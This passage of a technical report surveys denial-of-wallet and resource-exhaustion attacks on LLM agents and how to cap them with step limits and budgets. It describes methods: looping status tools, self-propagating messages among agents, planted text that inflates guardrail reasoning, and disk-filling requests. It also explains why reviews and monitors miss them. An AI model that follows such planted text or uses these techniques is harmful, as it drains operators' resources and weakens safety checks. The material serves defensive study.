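| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 → 154,844 (2.87×) | 719 → 3,667 (5.10×) | $0.008 → $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 → 310,394 (5.12×) | 343 → 5,333 (15.55×) | $0.19 → $1.01 |

Across all levels, input tokens rose by factors of 2.74 to 16.40. The emulator's factor of 658, which counts output tokens, is about 40 times the highest of these. There are two main reasons for the gap.

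One reason is that OpenClaw gives the agent a command line, so a model can write a short script to generate the long argument instead of writing it out token by token. Gemini began by writing parts of the argument itself and then changed its approach, while DeepSeek used a script from early on. No model's median output exceeded 5,333 tokens, compared with more than 57,000 in the emulator. The baseline does not explain this difference, because normal requests produced a similar amount of output in both studies, mostly a few hundred tokens.

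A high baseline limits the relative increase in input tokens. Before acting, a deployed agent reads its standing instructions, descriptions of its tools, and the text of every enabled skill. A normal request to Claude used 60,593 input tokens. But the absolute increase was still large, with Gemini reading an extra 205,000 tokens at the highest level because the host resent the accumulated history with every stage. Zhang and colleagues built their attack on retained tool results around the same effect.

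Caching reduces the cost of repeated input. About 91% of Gemini's input tokens in the most intense attack came from the cache. Dong and colleagues calculated costs at list prices without a caching discount, so their dollar figures are upper bounds.

The most expensive case came at the highest level, where Claude filled its available context, shortened the history and continued, but never returned the expected result. It cost about five times as much as a normal request, but a security team that counted only attacks with a correct answer would miss it.

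How visible the attack is depends on how people use the agent. A chat window may show every repeated call, a terminal only brief progress messages, and a scheduled run nothing, though the calls still appear in the logs and usage records. The researchers tested only one agent program. They also kept scheduled runs switched off to limit their own bill, so their figures do not include an attack that restarts every hour. Even so, the results suggest that ratios from an emulator are a poor guide to the bill for a deployed agent.

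### A truthful tool on a busy system

The verification stages in a malicious skill serve no real purpose, so a careful reviewer could question them. Yu and colleagues tested an attack that avoids this weakness. They ran it on work that companies now give to agents, such as service tickets, customer support and team communication.

The attacker in this scenario is a customer of a software provider that charges a flat subscription but pays for each model call. Customers may propose outside tools, which the provider reviews before connecting them. The attacker therefore controls one tool and the wording of a request, while the provider controls the agent, the other tools and the systems behind them.

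The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker submits a tool that reports whether a background process has finished, for example the synchronisation of a staff directory. The tool reports the truth, and each call to it ends promptly.
2. The attacker asks the agent to do an ordinary piece of work and to confirm that the background process has finished.
3. The agent does the work and then calls the status tool.
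4. Meanwhile, other people and programs continue to change the directory, so the tool correctly reports that synchronisation is incomplete.
5. The agent checks again, and continues until the status changes or the host stops the run.

The agent repeats calls because it is reasonably trying to do what the user asked, though neither the tool nor the request contains an instruction to repeat anything. The waste begins after the original work, such as creating a chat channel, is already complete.

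### Results on business tasks

Yu and colleagues tested four models on selected tasks from five benchmarks of enterprise work. The geometric mean of the 20 amplification factors, which gives a single extreme value less weight than an ordinary average would, was 10.30. The models differed considerably:

| Model | Geometric mean over the five benchmarks | Calls to create a channel and post a message (limit 200) | Calls in an office-work benchmark (limit 120) |
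|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.30× | 5 → 200 | 2 → 120 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 17.75× | 6 → 201 | 2 → 120 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 8.07× | 5 → 200 | 2 → 16 |
| Sonnet-5 | 4.07× | 5 → 26 | 2 → 17 |

Many of these factors depend on the limit. Qwen's factor on the office-work benchmark was 60 because its normal run took two calls and the limit was 120. On another benchmark, normal runs already took 28 to 40 calls and the limit was 40 turns, so no model's factor exceeded 1.73. The mean of 10.30 includes such cases and would have been different with other limits.

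Sonnet's results are better evidence of the model's own behavior, because it stopped long before the limit in both tasks in the table. A company should not rely on Sonnet stopping early, because it also produced the highest factor in the study, 93.88 for API requests, in a simulated collection of apps.

The rise from 5 to 200 calls occurred in all three repetitions on Qwen, and the agent had created the channel and posted the message each time. The researchers kept no record of the reviewers' verdicts on that tool and request. The case is therefore evidence of how long an agent will keep checking, but not evidence that a provider would have approved the tool.

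Other features of the study also suggest that the mean describes favourable cases. Yu and colleagues selected the tasks, and for three of the five benchmarks they compared the largest number of calls in any attacked run with the median number in normal runs. Most importantly, they simulated the background updates without using a real directory or ticketing system, and they did not measure how often a real update stays unfinished long enough to sustain the loop.

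The effect on tokens is harder to estimate than the effect on calls. In a smaller set of runs with a limit of 40 turns, the agents used a median of 8.70 times as many tokens as in normal runs. Counting the repeated history only once gives an estimate of 1.62 times. The provider's extra cost probably lies between these figures and depends on its discount for cached text. Caching the model's input doesn't reduce the load on the connected system, which still has to answer every status request.

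### Which part causes the loop

To find out what the attack depends on, the researchers ran the channel task on Qwen with a 40-turn limit, changing one element at a time. The table gives the median number of calls.

| Condition | All tool calls | Calls to the status tool | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status tool installed, original request | 4 | 0 | Normally |
| Request for confirmation, no status tool | 7 | 0 | Normally |
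| Both, with no new updates | 5 | 1 | Normally |
| Both, with ten updates and then none | 37 | 33 | Normally |
| Both, with continuing updates | 40 | 36 | At the limit |
| Both, with continuing updates, but the tool checks only the version it first saw | 22 | 18 | Normally |
| Both, with a tool that always reports unfinished work | 40 | 36 | At the limit |

Neither the tool nor the request had much effect alone, and even together they depended on background activity. In the simulation, a new update arrived every three seconds and the synchroniser took four seconds to apply each one, so the backlog kept growing. A real system that keeps up with its updates would eventually reach a finished state, and the loop would end.

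The run with ten updates could easily happen without an attacker. An employee who asks for the same confirmation on a busy morning would cause 37 calls instead of five. The simulated backlog takes less than a minute to clear, but the agent checked it 33 times because nothing made it wait between checks.

The condition that took 22 calls suggests a better design for status tools. The tool records the newest update at its first call and reports completion once the system has applied that update, even if newer ones are still waiting. This gives the agent a fixed target, so the run ends normally. This is probably the check most users want when they ask whether their changes have gone through. Some waste remains, since 22 calls is still more than four times the normal number.

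When updates kept arriving, a tool that always falsely reported unfinished work produced exactly as many calls as one that reported accurately. Accurate reports do not lengthen the loop, but they contain no false statements for a reviewer to find.

The tool alone generally does little, but in other runs Yu and colleagues gave it a description that emphasised completion, and the agent sometimes checked its work repeatedly with no added request. The results for one of the five enterprise benchmarks come from this version of the attack. A provider that screened only its customers' requests would miss this version.

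An honest mistake in a request can also trigger many tool calls. When the researchers added an unrelated request that the available tools could not fulfil, the agent made about 25 calls looking for a suitable tool and never used the status tool.

### Why separate reviews miss the attack

Yu and colleagues tested their attack and versions of three earlier ones on the channel task and a file-merging task, using Qwen and Sonnet with a limit of 40 turns. Their attack multiplied tool calls by 7 to 10 while updates continued, but by at most 1.5 when the background work had finished. The version of LoopTrap multiplied them by 2 to 10 whether or not updates continued. The version of *Sponge Tool Attack* multiplied them by less than 2, and the version of A2M, a 2026 attack that works through the text a tool returns, by at most 1.5.

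The comparison tested the earlier attacks in reduced form, so it does not establish which attack is strongest. LoopTrap used a single hand-written strategy instead of its program that adapts to each model and task. *Sponge Tool Attack* had only four rounds to improve its wording, and A2M reused a single published text.

It is more informative about detection. If an attack also wastes calls on an idle system, a provider can notice it in a test environment, where little else is happening. The paired attack looks almost normal there and wastes calls heavily only in live use. A source-code review rejected all the A2M and LoopTrap tools but accepted both tools from the paired attack. In a separate test of 22 status tools, five automated checks raised no alerts, one research detector flagged three tools, and another flagged one. All of these checks examined the tools without the accompanying request.

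The reviewers were right in a narrow sense, because the code ends promptly, its output is accurate, and an honest customer might make the same request. The excess calls occur only when the tool, the request and a busy system are combined, and nobody examined the three together. A provider can improve its review by running each proposed tool with realistic requests while the connected system is under load, and counting the calls.

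This will not catch everything, because customers write new requests every day and the provider cannot test them all in advance. The host therefore also needs limits that apply no matter how reasonable the next call looks. They must cap both the number of calls and the tokens in each, because the altered tool server caused its damage in only six calls.

The factors in the table below measure different resources against different baselines, so they do not rank the attacks by danger.

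| Study | Entry point | Resource measured | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Text in content that the agent reads | Agent steps | Same task without the attack | 3.57× on average, peak 25× |
| Li and colleagues | Planted text that leads to the attacker's page | Reasoning tokens | Same type of task without the attack | 5.1–10.8× |
| Zhou and colleagues | Text of one tool server | Output tokens per query | Same queries with the unaltered server | 65.5–658× |
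| Lee and colleagues | 14 tools on three servers | Input and output tokens | Same problems without the 14 tools | 5.5–142.4× in a coding assistant, 1.04–14.59× in a general agent |
| Dong and colleagues | Installed skill | Input tokens | Comparable normal request | 2.74–16.40× |
| Yu and colleagues | Status tool, usually with a matching request | Tool calls | Original task with the original tools | 10.30× (geometric mean), including a rise from 5 to 200 calls |

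## How the load spreads to other agents, guardrails and machines

A tool that withholds its result keeps one agent busy, but the extra work stays in that agent's run and the systems it calls. Load can also spread beyond the run. A message can tie up the other agents in a workflow, a document can tie up the model that checks agents' actions, and files from old runs can fill the disk of a machine that many people share. Most limits count something within a single run, so they miss much of this wider load.

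### Spreading errors and spreading load

The Cascading Failures entry (ASI08) in OWASP's list for agentic applications is mainly about the spread of errors rather than load. The working group's draft of the entry, Henderson and Nagpal's *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, describes a single error that passes from one agent to another and causes system-wide harm. The error may be a hallucination, a malicious input, a corrupted tool or a compromised memory. Tenable (2025) similarly summarises the entry in the published list as one error or false signal that spreads through linked agents. Snyk's training course *Cascading Failures* adds that the entry is defined by how a fault fans out, wherever it began.

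AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* describes a case in which an agent stores an invented fact in memory and every agent that reads it treats it as true. Suppose the agent that handles the double charge records that the company owes the customer three refunds. A billing agent pays them, and a reporting agent adds them to the monthly figures. Each agent may make its usual number of calls, so the usage records look normal even though the company has lost money.

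Load can spread without any false information. The status tool that Yu and colleagues tested kept the agent busy by sending it accurate reports. A fact-check would find only the false refunds, and a call counter would find only the excess calls.

*OWASP ASI08*, a summary of that entry by the security vendor PointGuard AI, lists controls including isolation between agents, short-lived credentials, tamper-evident logs, and circuit breakers between the planning and executing agents. Isolation and circuit breakers can also contain load, if the breakers measure calls or spending and not only errors.

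### Other agents

Some harmful messages disrupt agents' replies and add to their workload as they spread. In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a message that makes an agent send it back to itself and on to every agent it can communicate with. The repetition keeps the first agent occupied, and the agents that receive the message do the same. An agent blocked this way gives the same useless reply from then on. In theory, the message eventually reaches every agent connected to the first, directly or indirectly.

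When a message passes between agents that already exist, it can return to one that has already handled it. This differs from delegation, where each agent starts new ones and the tree of agents ends at some level.

The researchers built groups of agents in two open-source frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, using four models from OpenAI and Google. They gave the message to a random agent and ran each set-up ten times. They measured the share of agents that became blocked and how many rounds it took to peak. For comparison, they used an older attack that tells an agent to keep repeating its last action and to make the others do the same.

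When every agent could see every message, the new attack peaked in under two rounds on all four models. In groups of ten, it blocked between 30% and 92% of the agents, compared with 31% to 64% for the older attack. But it was weaker than the older attack with GPT-3.5 Turbo and five agents in AutoGen, where it blocked 22% compared with 74%.

The new attack had a clearer advantage when each agent could communicate with only some of the others. The table gives averages over the four models:

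| Shape of the network | Agents blocked, new attack | Agents blocked, older attack | Rounds to peak, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star (one central agent linked to all the others) | 95% | 75% | 4.0 |
| Cycle | 91% | 52% | 4.9 |
| Chain | 83% | 44% | 6.0 |
| Tree | 80% | 45% | 5.8 |
| Random links | 72% | 42% | 6.1 |

In a star, a message can reach every agent in two steps through the centre. In a chain, a single agent that fails to repeat the message stops it from reaching all the agents beyond, but in a cycle the message can still reach them from the other direction. These differences probably explain most of the ranking. The ranking matters in practice because the common design of a supervisor with several workers is a star.

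The study measures how far the message spreads but reports no token counts or bills. The agents talked freely instead of doing business tasks. The models are now old, and newer ones may be less likely to repeat the message.

A monitoring model that rated the agents' messages for danger intercepted fewer than a quarter of the attacks. Its instructions covered violence, pornography and other safety hazards, but the attacks used harmless-looking messages that kept coming back.

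A per-agent turn limit does not detect the spread, because no single agent has to exceed it. A cap on delegation depth doesn't help either, because no agent starts another. The host needs to count the whole group's turns against the request that started them.

### Guardrails

If an agent's host uses a guardrail, the agent has to wait for a verdict before each action. The guardrail reads the same outside text as the agent, so an attacker who can add to that text can delay the agent without influencing its decisions.

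*From Shield to Target* tested an attack that plants text to make a guardrail write an extremely long assessment. Guardrails usually work through a list of risks before they reach a verdict. The planted text resembles a longer version of that list, so the guardrail processes it as part of the assessment. Unrelated puzzles have little effect because the guardrail only inspects them. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the new attack lengthened the reasoning by a factor of 27.7, while six earlier attacks reached at most 1.2. The researchers developed the text on a small open guardrail model, but it also worked on other models, lengthening the reasoning by a factor of up to 63.4 on DeepSeek-V3.2.

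They then tried the attack in workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents, where a guardrail checked what the agents passed to each other. The 25 tasks came from five fields, including healthcare, finance and law. The factors below compare the guardrail's token use and response time with those in a normal run:

| Where the planted text entered | Tokens, average | Tokens, peak | Time, average | Time, peak |
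|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output | 9.7× | 115.8× | 10.3× | 106.0× |
| Message from another agent | 7.2× | 115.2× | 8.0× | 148.2× |
| Shared memory | 4.3× | 40.3× | 3.3× | 27.8× |
| User's instruction | 1.6× | 4.1× | 1.6× | 3.4× |

The slowest check took 730.8 seconds. The largest outputs exceeded 82,000 tokens and stopped only when they hit the output cap. The averages are much lower and vary by field, from 12.3 times the normal token count in healthcare to 1.3 times in law.

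The planted text can remain effective after agents rewrite it for each other. The agents removed security terms and instructions about how to reason, but they kept tables, headings, dates and figures. In one case, an agent with no malicious purpose made the attack stronger by rearranging the web content it had collected into tables, and the guardrail's reasoning grew from 135 characters to 20,425.

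The layout of the workflow determines which other agents have to wait. When one agent passed a document to three specialists, the document triggered three checks. In a four-stage pipeline, the delays added up across the stages. The effect on other work was greatest when a supervisor's four workers shared a guardrail that handled one check at a time. Text planted in one worker's input took up more than 12 minutes of guardrail time. The other workers had clean input but waited 113 to 146 seconds, and throughput fell by 23.3%.

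A planted document can also affect later runs. In OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, text in a project's README file multiplied the amount of security reasoning by 25.9 on average. The file stays in the project and affects every later session that reads it, including other developers' sessions. By the paper's estimate, the checks for a single task would take over 59 minutes instead of 138 seconds. This figure appears to be calculated from averages for a 15-action task rather than measured. The results table also lists only three tasks for the README file, although the paper describes a test on 20.

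The agent's turn and tool-call counters don't increase while the guardrail runs, because the agent hasn't taken its next action yet. If the company meters the guardrail separately, the agent's token budget doesn't include the guardrail's tokens either. A time limit stops the check, but the host must then handle the action without a verdict.

The researchers tried both options with a web agent on ten shopping tasks and a limit of 30 seconds per check:

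| Condition | Tasks completed | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Attack, host allows the action after a timeout | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Attack, host blocks the action after a timeout | 3 of 10 | 34 |

With so few tasks, a difference of one or two completions means little, so the individual actions are more informative. When the host allowed actions after a timeout, the agent submitted a payment that the guardrail had not reviewed. When the host blocked them, it refused 34 of 55 actions. A company can reduce the damage by matching how the host responds to a timeout to the action, for example by allowing a search but holding a payment for a person to approve.

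The paper argues that a more capable guardrail would make the problem worse because it follows the planted structure more faithfully, but its results are mixed. In a test of the web attack on different models, response time rose 27.6-fold on GPT-4o-mini but only 6.89-fold on DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

A guardrail trained to give brief verdicts held up better. In testing, it produced long outputs only when forced to continue past its normal stopping point, which requires control over the server that runs it. An attacker who only plants a document doesn't have that control. But a guardrail with less room to reason may miss actions whose harm depends on context.

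### Machines

When a program opens a file, starts another process or connects to a database, it uses resources such as memory, disk space or one of a limited number of connections. A well-written program releases these when it no longer needs them. If a program doesn't, memory and connections usually stay occupied until the process ends. A file stays on the disk even after that, and a background process can keep running after the agent has reported back to the user.

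Agents make this old problem harder because developers cannot predict which file or result the model will need later, so they tend to keep everything. Luo, Dai and colleagues found this tendency in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, when they examined 20 open-source agents that run as web services. They discovered 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of the agents. Each vulnerability let someone with ordinary access exhaust the machine's memory or disk by sending requests. The study did not cover processes or connections.

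The researchers' tool, AgentDoS, first searches an agent's code for places that store user-influenced data without a size limit. A language model then writes requests designed to reach that code. The tool measures memory and disk use after each attempt and refines the requests until the agent stops responding. Testing one agent cost about $44 in model fees on average.

The test machines had only the minimum resources each agent required, or 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk where the developers specified no minimum. The test files were as large as 30 GB. A larger server would take longer to fill, but the code would still lack the same limits.

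How an attacker can exhaust a resource depends on when the agent releases it:

| When the agent releases the resource | Share of 2,025 places in the code | Vulnerabilities found | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the request | 77.3% | 17 | Use up the resource in one request |
| At the end of the session | 14.1% | 5, all in memory | Repeat requests within one session |
| Never | 8.6% | 14, all on disk | Repeat requests over any number of sessions |

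Resources that the agent never releases account for less than a tenth of the places in the code but more than a third of the vulnerabilities.

One agent's download tool had a 30-second timeout, which limited each file to about 300 MB, and each session was capped at about ten requests. Both limits worked as intended, but the files stayed on the disk after a session ended, and each new session reset the request count. At 300 MB each, 34 downloads would fill a 10 GB disk, and a user could make that many in four sessions. Ordinary use would eventually fill the disk too.

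Token counts can miss growth in memory as well. Another agent saved every database result throughout the session but by default sent none of them back to the model. The input therefore stayed short and never reached the model's limit, while the stored results could grow until the machine ran out of memory.

Luo and colleagues point out that an attacker can fill a machine almost to its limit, so that the next user's normal request exhausts it. An administrator who looks only at that last request will blame the wrong person. The records needed to investigate can also add to the load. In the five best-known agents, 62.1% of the places that stored data permanently did so for operational purposes such as logging, and the rest held files that tools had downloaded.

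AutoGPT's developers fixed one vulnerability by limiting each download to 100 MB and each run's directory to 1 GB, and by deleting the directory when the task ends. Deletion prevents files from building up between runs if they all stay in that directory. In SuperAGI, another agent in the study, a crafted file name could place a download outside the directory the agent cleared. The 1 GB limit also applies to each run separately, so ten simultaneous runs could still fill a 10 GB disk.

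## Setting step limits

A step limit caps the turns, tool calls or depth of delegation in a run. It is the simplest control a host has, because the host only has to keep count and refuse to go past the limit. Like AutoGPT's cap on disk space, many step limits restrict each run but not the total across runs. Whether a step limit contains a cascade depends on what the host counts, where it keeps the count and when it resets it.

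### What to count

Each kind of limit cuts a different factor in the worst-case calculation and leaves others free to grow.

| What the host counts | What the limit cuts | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Model calls, and with them the repeated input | Tool calls within a turn, length of each reply |
| Tool calls per turn | Fan-out from a single model output | Number of turns |
| All tool calls in a run | Turns multiplied by calls per turn | Backend requests and retries behind each call |
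| Consecutive calls to one tool | Repeated status checks and repeated failures | Loops that pass through several tools |
| Delegation depth | Levels in the tree of agents | Number of agents that each agent starts |
| Elapsed time | Slow turns, long waits between retries | Calls that are fast or run in parallel |

With a cap of five consecutive calls to one tool, the status-tool loop that Yu and colleagues measured would have ended after five checks. The cap would do little against the 14 tools that Lee and colleagues tested, because they send the agent from one tool to the next, which resets the count.

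Depth limits have a similar gap. The app-building platform Bubble offers a depth limit for workflows that start other workflows. Its *Infinite recursion protection* defines depth as the number of times in a row that workflows schedule themselves or one another, so a workflow that starts a thousand others adds only one level.

A time limit works only if something can interrupt the work in progress. Some hosts check elapsed time only before each model call, so a tool that hangs for ten minutes can overrun a 30-second deadline by nearly ten minutes. Timeouts that restart whenever new output arrives are useful for long, legitimate replies, but they won't stop a guardrail that keeps generating output.

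### What the frameworks count

Most developers get the agent loop from a framework, a library that usually also includes a way to limit the loop. The table covers LangGraph and LangChain, two related frameworks from the company LangChain, and the agent software development kits (SDKs) from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Framework | What it counts | Documented default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
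| LangGraph | Supersteps, which are rounds of its scheduler | 25 | Raises an error |
| LangChain, model-call limit | Model calls in a run or a stored conversation | None | Ends the run with a message, or raises an error |
| LangChain, tool-call limit | Calls to all tools or to one named tool | None | Blocks the excess calls and lets the model continue, unless the developer chooses to end the run or raise an error |
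| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns | 10 | Raises an error |
| Claude Agent SDK | Turns | None | Ends the run with an error result and no final response |

LangChain's documentation for LangGraph lists a default limit of 25 supersteps. Tessl, which publishes documentation for software packages, lists a default of ten turns for OpenAI's kit. CrewAI, another framework, has an iteration cap called max_iter. Teams that use CrewAI or Google's Agent Development Kit should look up the default in their installed version.

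Setting every limit explicitly is safer than relying on defaults, which can change a great deal in an upgrade. For example, Cloudflare's *Workflows step limit increased to 25,000 steps per instance* (2026) announced that the default for paid workflows had risen from 1,024 steps to 10,000.

A limit of 25 supersteps can allow more than 25 calls. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a developer posting as nirgi reported a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls that finished under a limit of 50. Another forum member, pawel-twardziak, found in the source code that each model call takes one superstep, and so does each round of tool calls, however many calls the round contains. The run's 17 model calls and about 16 rounds of tool calls therefore come to roughly 33 supersteps.

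Developers can also add their own steps before or after each model call, for example to trim the history, and these count too. Ignoring steps that occur once per run, the largest number of model calls is

**limit ÷ (2 + added steps per model call)**

A limit of 25 therefore allows 12 model calls in a plain agent and eight in an agent with one added step. It does not cap the number of tool calls in a round.

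By default, LangChain's tool-call limit returns an error message for each excess call but leaves it to the model to end the run. A model that keeps requesting the blocked tool no longer burdens the service behind it, but each request still uses a turn. Developers therefore also need a model-call limit, which they must set themselves because LangChain's *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* has no default limit.

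The effect of a step limit also depends on when its count restarts. In LangChain's *toolCallLimitMiddleware*, the run count covers only the calls since the last human message, while the conversation count continues across runs. If an automatic email reply enters the conversation as a human message, the run count restarts with every reply. If each reply opens a new ticket and a new conversation, both counts restart.

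Versions of Anthropic's documentation differ on what counts as a turn. One counts every turn with tool calls plus one for the final answer, while another counts only the turns with tool calls. The complaint-handling run from the first section would need a limit of six under the first definition and five under the second. A short test with a low limit shows which definition the installed version follows.

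Step limits should be tested on the production system, because the limit in the code is not always the limit in force. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf described an app with a limit of 100 that worked on the developer's own machine but still stopped at 25 on LangChain's hosting service. That limit was stricter than intended, but a setting that fails to take effect can also leave a looser one in place. One LangChain product also rejects any value below 25 and uses the next configured value or the default instead because, according to LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*, a lower one would break valid runs. An administrator who enters 15 may therefore get a higher limit without noticing.

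### Loops that no limit covers

A program may not use a limit that is available to it. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched open-source agent projects for "infinite agentic loops", which they define as failures in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers model calls, tool calls, other agents or workflow steps, with no effective stopping condition on that path. A loop counts even if it eventually stops, as long as only the model's output, a tool's result or some other outside event can end it.

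Their scanner, IAL-Scan, examines source code without running it:

1. It translates each project's loops, model calls, tool calls, stored data and limits into a common format. It does this for eight frameworks, because a loop may exist only as a setting that routes one workflow step back to an earlier one.
2. It connects these elements in a graph and finds the groups in which every element can lead back to every other.
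3. It keeps a group only if the agent can reach it in operation and if the repeated steps include agent actions, costly calls or data that grows with each pass.
4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole feedback path. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5, reviews the code around ambiguous candidates and discards those that appear harmless.

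The researchers scanned 6,549 Python repositories. The first four steps produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model reduced these to 74 reports. Two of the researchers then read the code behind each report and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The most common patterns were uncapped retries (17), uncapped repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents without a turn limit (14). The six false alarms had limits in places where the scanner could not recognise them, such as a counter outside the loop.

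Of the scanner's 74 reports, 68 were correct, a precision of 91.9%. Precision does not measure how many loops the scanner missed. As a partial check, Hou and colleagues had a coding agent and a standalone language model search the 264 projects where the scanner had already found a candidate. These flagged 239 more places in the code, of which seven were real failures. The search was not repeated in the other 6,285 projects. The 47 affected projects, under 1% of the total, are therefore a minimum, not an estimate of how common the problem is.

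The language model in the fifth step also gives different results from run to run. In three runs on the same 340 candidates, it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. A company that scans its own code can avoid this by skipping the step and reading every candidate, since the average was only 1.3 per affected project.

The reviewers confirmed the 68 failures by reading code and did not trigger them, so their finding that 65 could run up API costs describes what the code permits. The scan also excludes loops that stall for reasons visible only in the meaning of the text, and many attacks on agents work this way.

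### A loop inside a model wrapper

One of the confirmed failures, in an open-source project called bisheng, shows how a loop can escape a correctly set turn limit. The project uses a model wrapper, a piece of code that gives models from different providers the same interface so that the rest of the agent can call any of them in the same way. For models from the company Moonshot, the wrapper does more than pass on the request:

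1. The agent calls the wrapper once, as it would call any model.
2. The wrapper calls the Moonshot model.
3. If the model requests a web search, the wrapper adds the request and a tool message to the history.
4. The wrapper calls the model again with the longer history, and continues until the model gives a reason for finishing other than a tool call.

The code's break statement exits only the inner loop that reads the tool requests, so the outer loop continues. A hurried reviewer could mistake it for an exit from the outer loop too. Hou and colleagues found no cap on calls and no timeout on this path.

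A host that counts calls to the wrapper would record one turn even if the wrapper had called the model 50 times. A counter inside the wrapper would fix this, as would having the wrapper count each model call toward the same limit as the agent's other turns.

A limit can also fail because it restarts on each pass through a larger loop. Suppose one agent has at most ten turns to draft a report, and a second agent evaluates each draft and sends it back if it falls short. After 50 rejections, the first agent has taken up to 500 turns without exceeding its limit. Stopping this loop requires a cap on the number of drafts or on the whole exchange.

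Hou and colleagues list model-controlled termination, where the loop relies on the model to end it, as a cause in 26 of the 68 confirmed failures. In an assistant published by NVIDIA, the code repeats until the model returns either a tool call or usable text. Each empty reply adds a corrective message to the history and triggers another call. A model usually recovers after one or two attempts, so the code may work for months. The planted text in *LoopTrap* targets this reliance on the model's judgment. The host can reasonably end a run early when the model reports that it has finished, but it still needs a step limit that ends the run regardless.

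The limit has to be low enough to keep consumption down. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* notes that complex workflows may reach the default limit naturally, and it gives 1,000 as an example of a higher setting, which allows 500 model calls in a plain agent. With the token figures from the constructed example, a 500-turn run would process about 127 million input tokens if the model could accept so long a history. A limit of 25 allows 12 turns, which would process 114,000. The runs in *OverServe* that reached 200 calls stopped there only because the limit was 200.

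### One limit for the whole request

In the constructed example, the request can take 520 turns even though every agent stays within its limit of 40, because each new agent starts its own count at zero. Applying the 40-turn limit to the whole request reduces the worst case far more than removing a level of delegation does.

| Limit | Turns | Database attempts | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 turns for each of 13 agents | 520 | 70,200 | 12.2 million |
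| 40 turns for each agent, one level of delegation (four agents) | 160 | 21,600 | 3.76 million |
| 40 turns shared by the whole request | 40 | 5,400 | 940,000 |

The shared limit cuts database attempts by a factor of 13, to 5,400, which is still 108 times the 50 in a normal run. Part of the remaining excess comes from the 40 turns, four times the normal number. The rest comes from retries, which multiply each backend request by 27 and aren't affected by a step limit.

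Some frameworks count steps across agents in certain cases. In the OpenAI kit, an agent can hand the task to another agent. OpenAI describes this as a change of agent within the same loop, so the turn limit covers both. When an agent starts a separate run, the developer usually has to connect the counts.

One way to limit steps across agents is to give each user request an identifier, pass it along with every delegated task, and keep a single counter of the turns remaining for that request. The host deducts one turn before each model call and refuses the call if none remain. The check and the deduction must happen as one operation. Otherwise, several agents working in parallel can each read that one turn is left and all take it.

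The alternative is to divide the allowance among the agents. The first agent keeps 16 of the 40 turns and gives eight to each of the three agents it starts. Each of those must share its eight with any agents it starts. This needs no central counter, but one agent may run out of turns while another finishes with some left.

When agents share a turn counter, a single looping agent can use up all the turns. A lower cap on each agent, say 15, prevents this while the total limit stays at 40.

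### Choosing the number

Narrative, a vendor whose data platform runs agents, considers a limit of three rounds sensible for trivial prompts and says research tasks often need eight to 15. A company's own records are a better guide than these figures, because the number of rounds depends on the company's tools and tasks.

Suppose a company has records of 10,000 successful complaint runs. Half took ten turns or fewer, 99% took 24 or fewer, and 99.9% took 38 or fewer. A limit of 24 would have interrupted up to 100 of these runs, and a limit of 40 would have interrupted at most ten. Runs of a different type, such as research on a customer, need a separate distribution and probably a separate limit. If the company pools all types of runs, a limit that suits the longest task will be far too loose for the shortest.

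Two errors are common in such records. A run that an earlier limit cut short appears to have needed only the turns it used, when it may have needed many more. Some of the longest runs may also be loops or attacks, and a correct answer doesn't rule out an attack, because an attacked agent often returns one. Someone should read a sample of the longest runs before treating them as legitimate.

The limit also has to suit the systems behind the agent. In the constructed example, each turn can cause up to 135 database attempts. If the database has capacity for 4,000 attempts per request, the limit can be no higher than 29 turns, which would interrupt more legitimate runs than a limit of 40. The company could keep the limit at 40 by having one of the three retrying layers make two attempts instead of three. Each turn would then cause at most 90 database attempts, and 40 turns would cause at most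 3,600.

For LangChain agents, pawel-twardziak recommends basing the model-call and tool-call limits on what the product needs, and setting the superstep limit at five to ten times the worst case as a backstop. The example allows 15 model calls, 60 tool calls and 200 supersteps. This avoids the sudden error that LangGraph raises at the superstep limit, but 200 supersteps would still allow 100 model calls if the model-call limit failed to take effect.

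A step limit that is too low can increase consumption. Suppose a task needs 45 turns, but the host stops it at 40, after it has processed 940,000 input tokens. If the user restarts the task and it hits the same limit, the two failed runs use 1.88 million input tokens, about 60% more than the 1.17 million that one complete run would have used, and the user still has no answer.

Interrupted work can also do harm. If an agent stops after paying a refund but before recording it, the ticket looks untouched and the next run may pay the customer twice. The host can reduce this risk by reserving the last few turns for the agent to finish cleanly. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* shows the basic technique with a workflow that checks how many steps remain and, when two are left, ends and returns its results so far. A business agent should also record which actions it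 has completed, so that a person or a later run can continue from there.

Continuing a run past its step limit is safe only if someone decides to allow it. In LangGraph, a developer can save a run's state and resume it with a higher limit after the limit error, but a program that does this automatically in effect removes the limit. Docker's agent software offers to continue when a run reaches its iteration limit. When a run reaches a budget, the software ends it, and only a configuration change allows more.

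## Setting budgets for tokens and money

A step limit counts a turn that costs a tenth of a cent the same as one that costs a dollar. A budget caps the tokens or money that a run, user or organisation may use, so it also limits large steps, such as the six calls in which the altered tool server made a model write about 90,000 tokens. Many runs have no budget. Docker's agent software, for example, can cap a run's money, tokens or working time across all its agents, but according to Docker's *Budget*, a run is unlimited unless the developer declares a cap.

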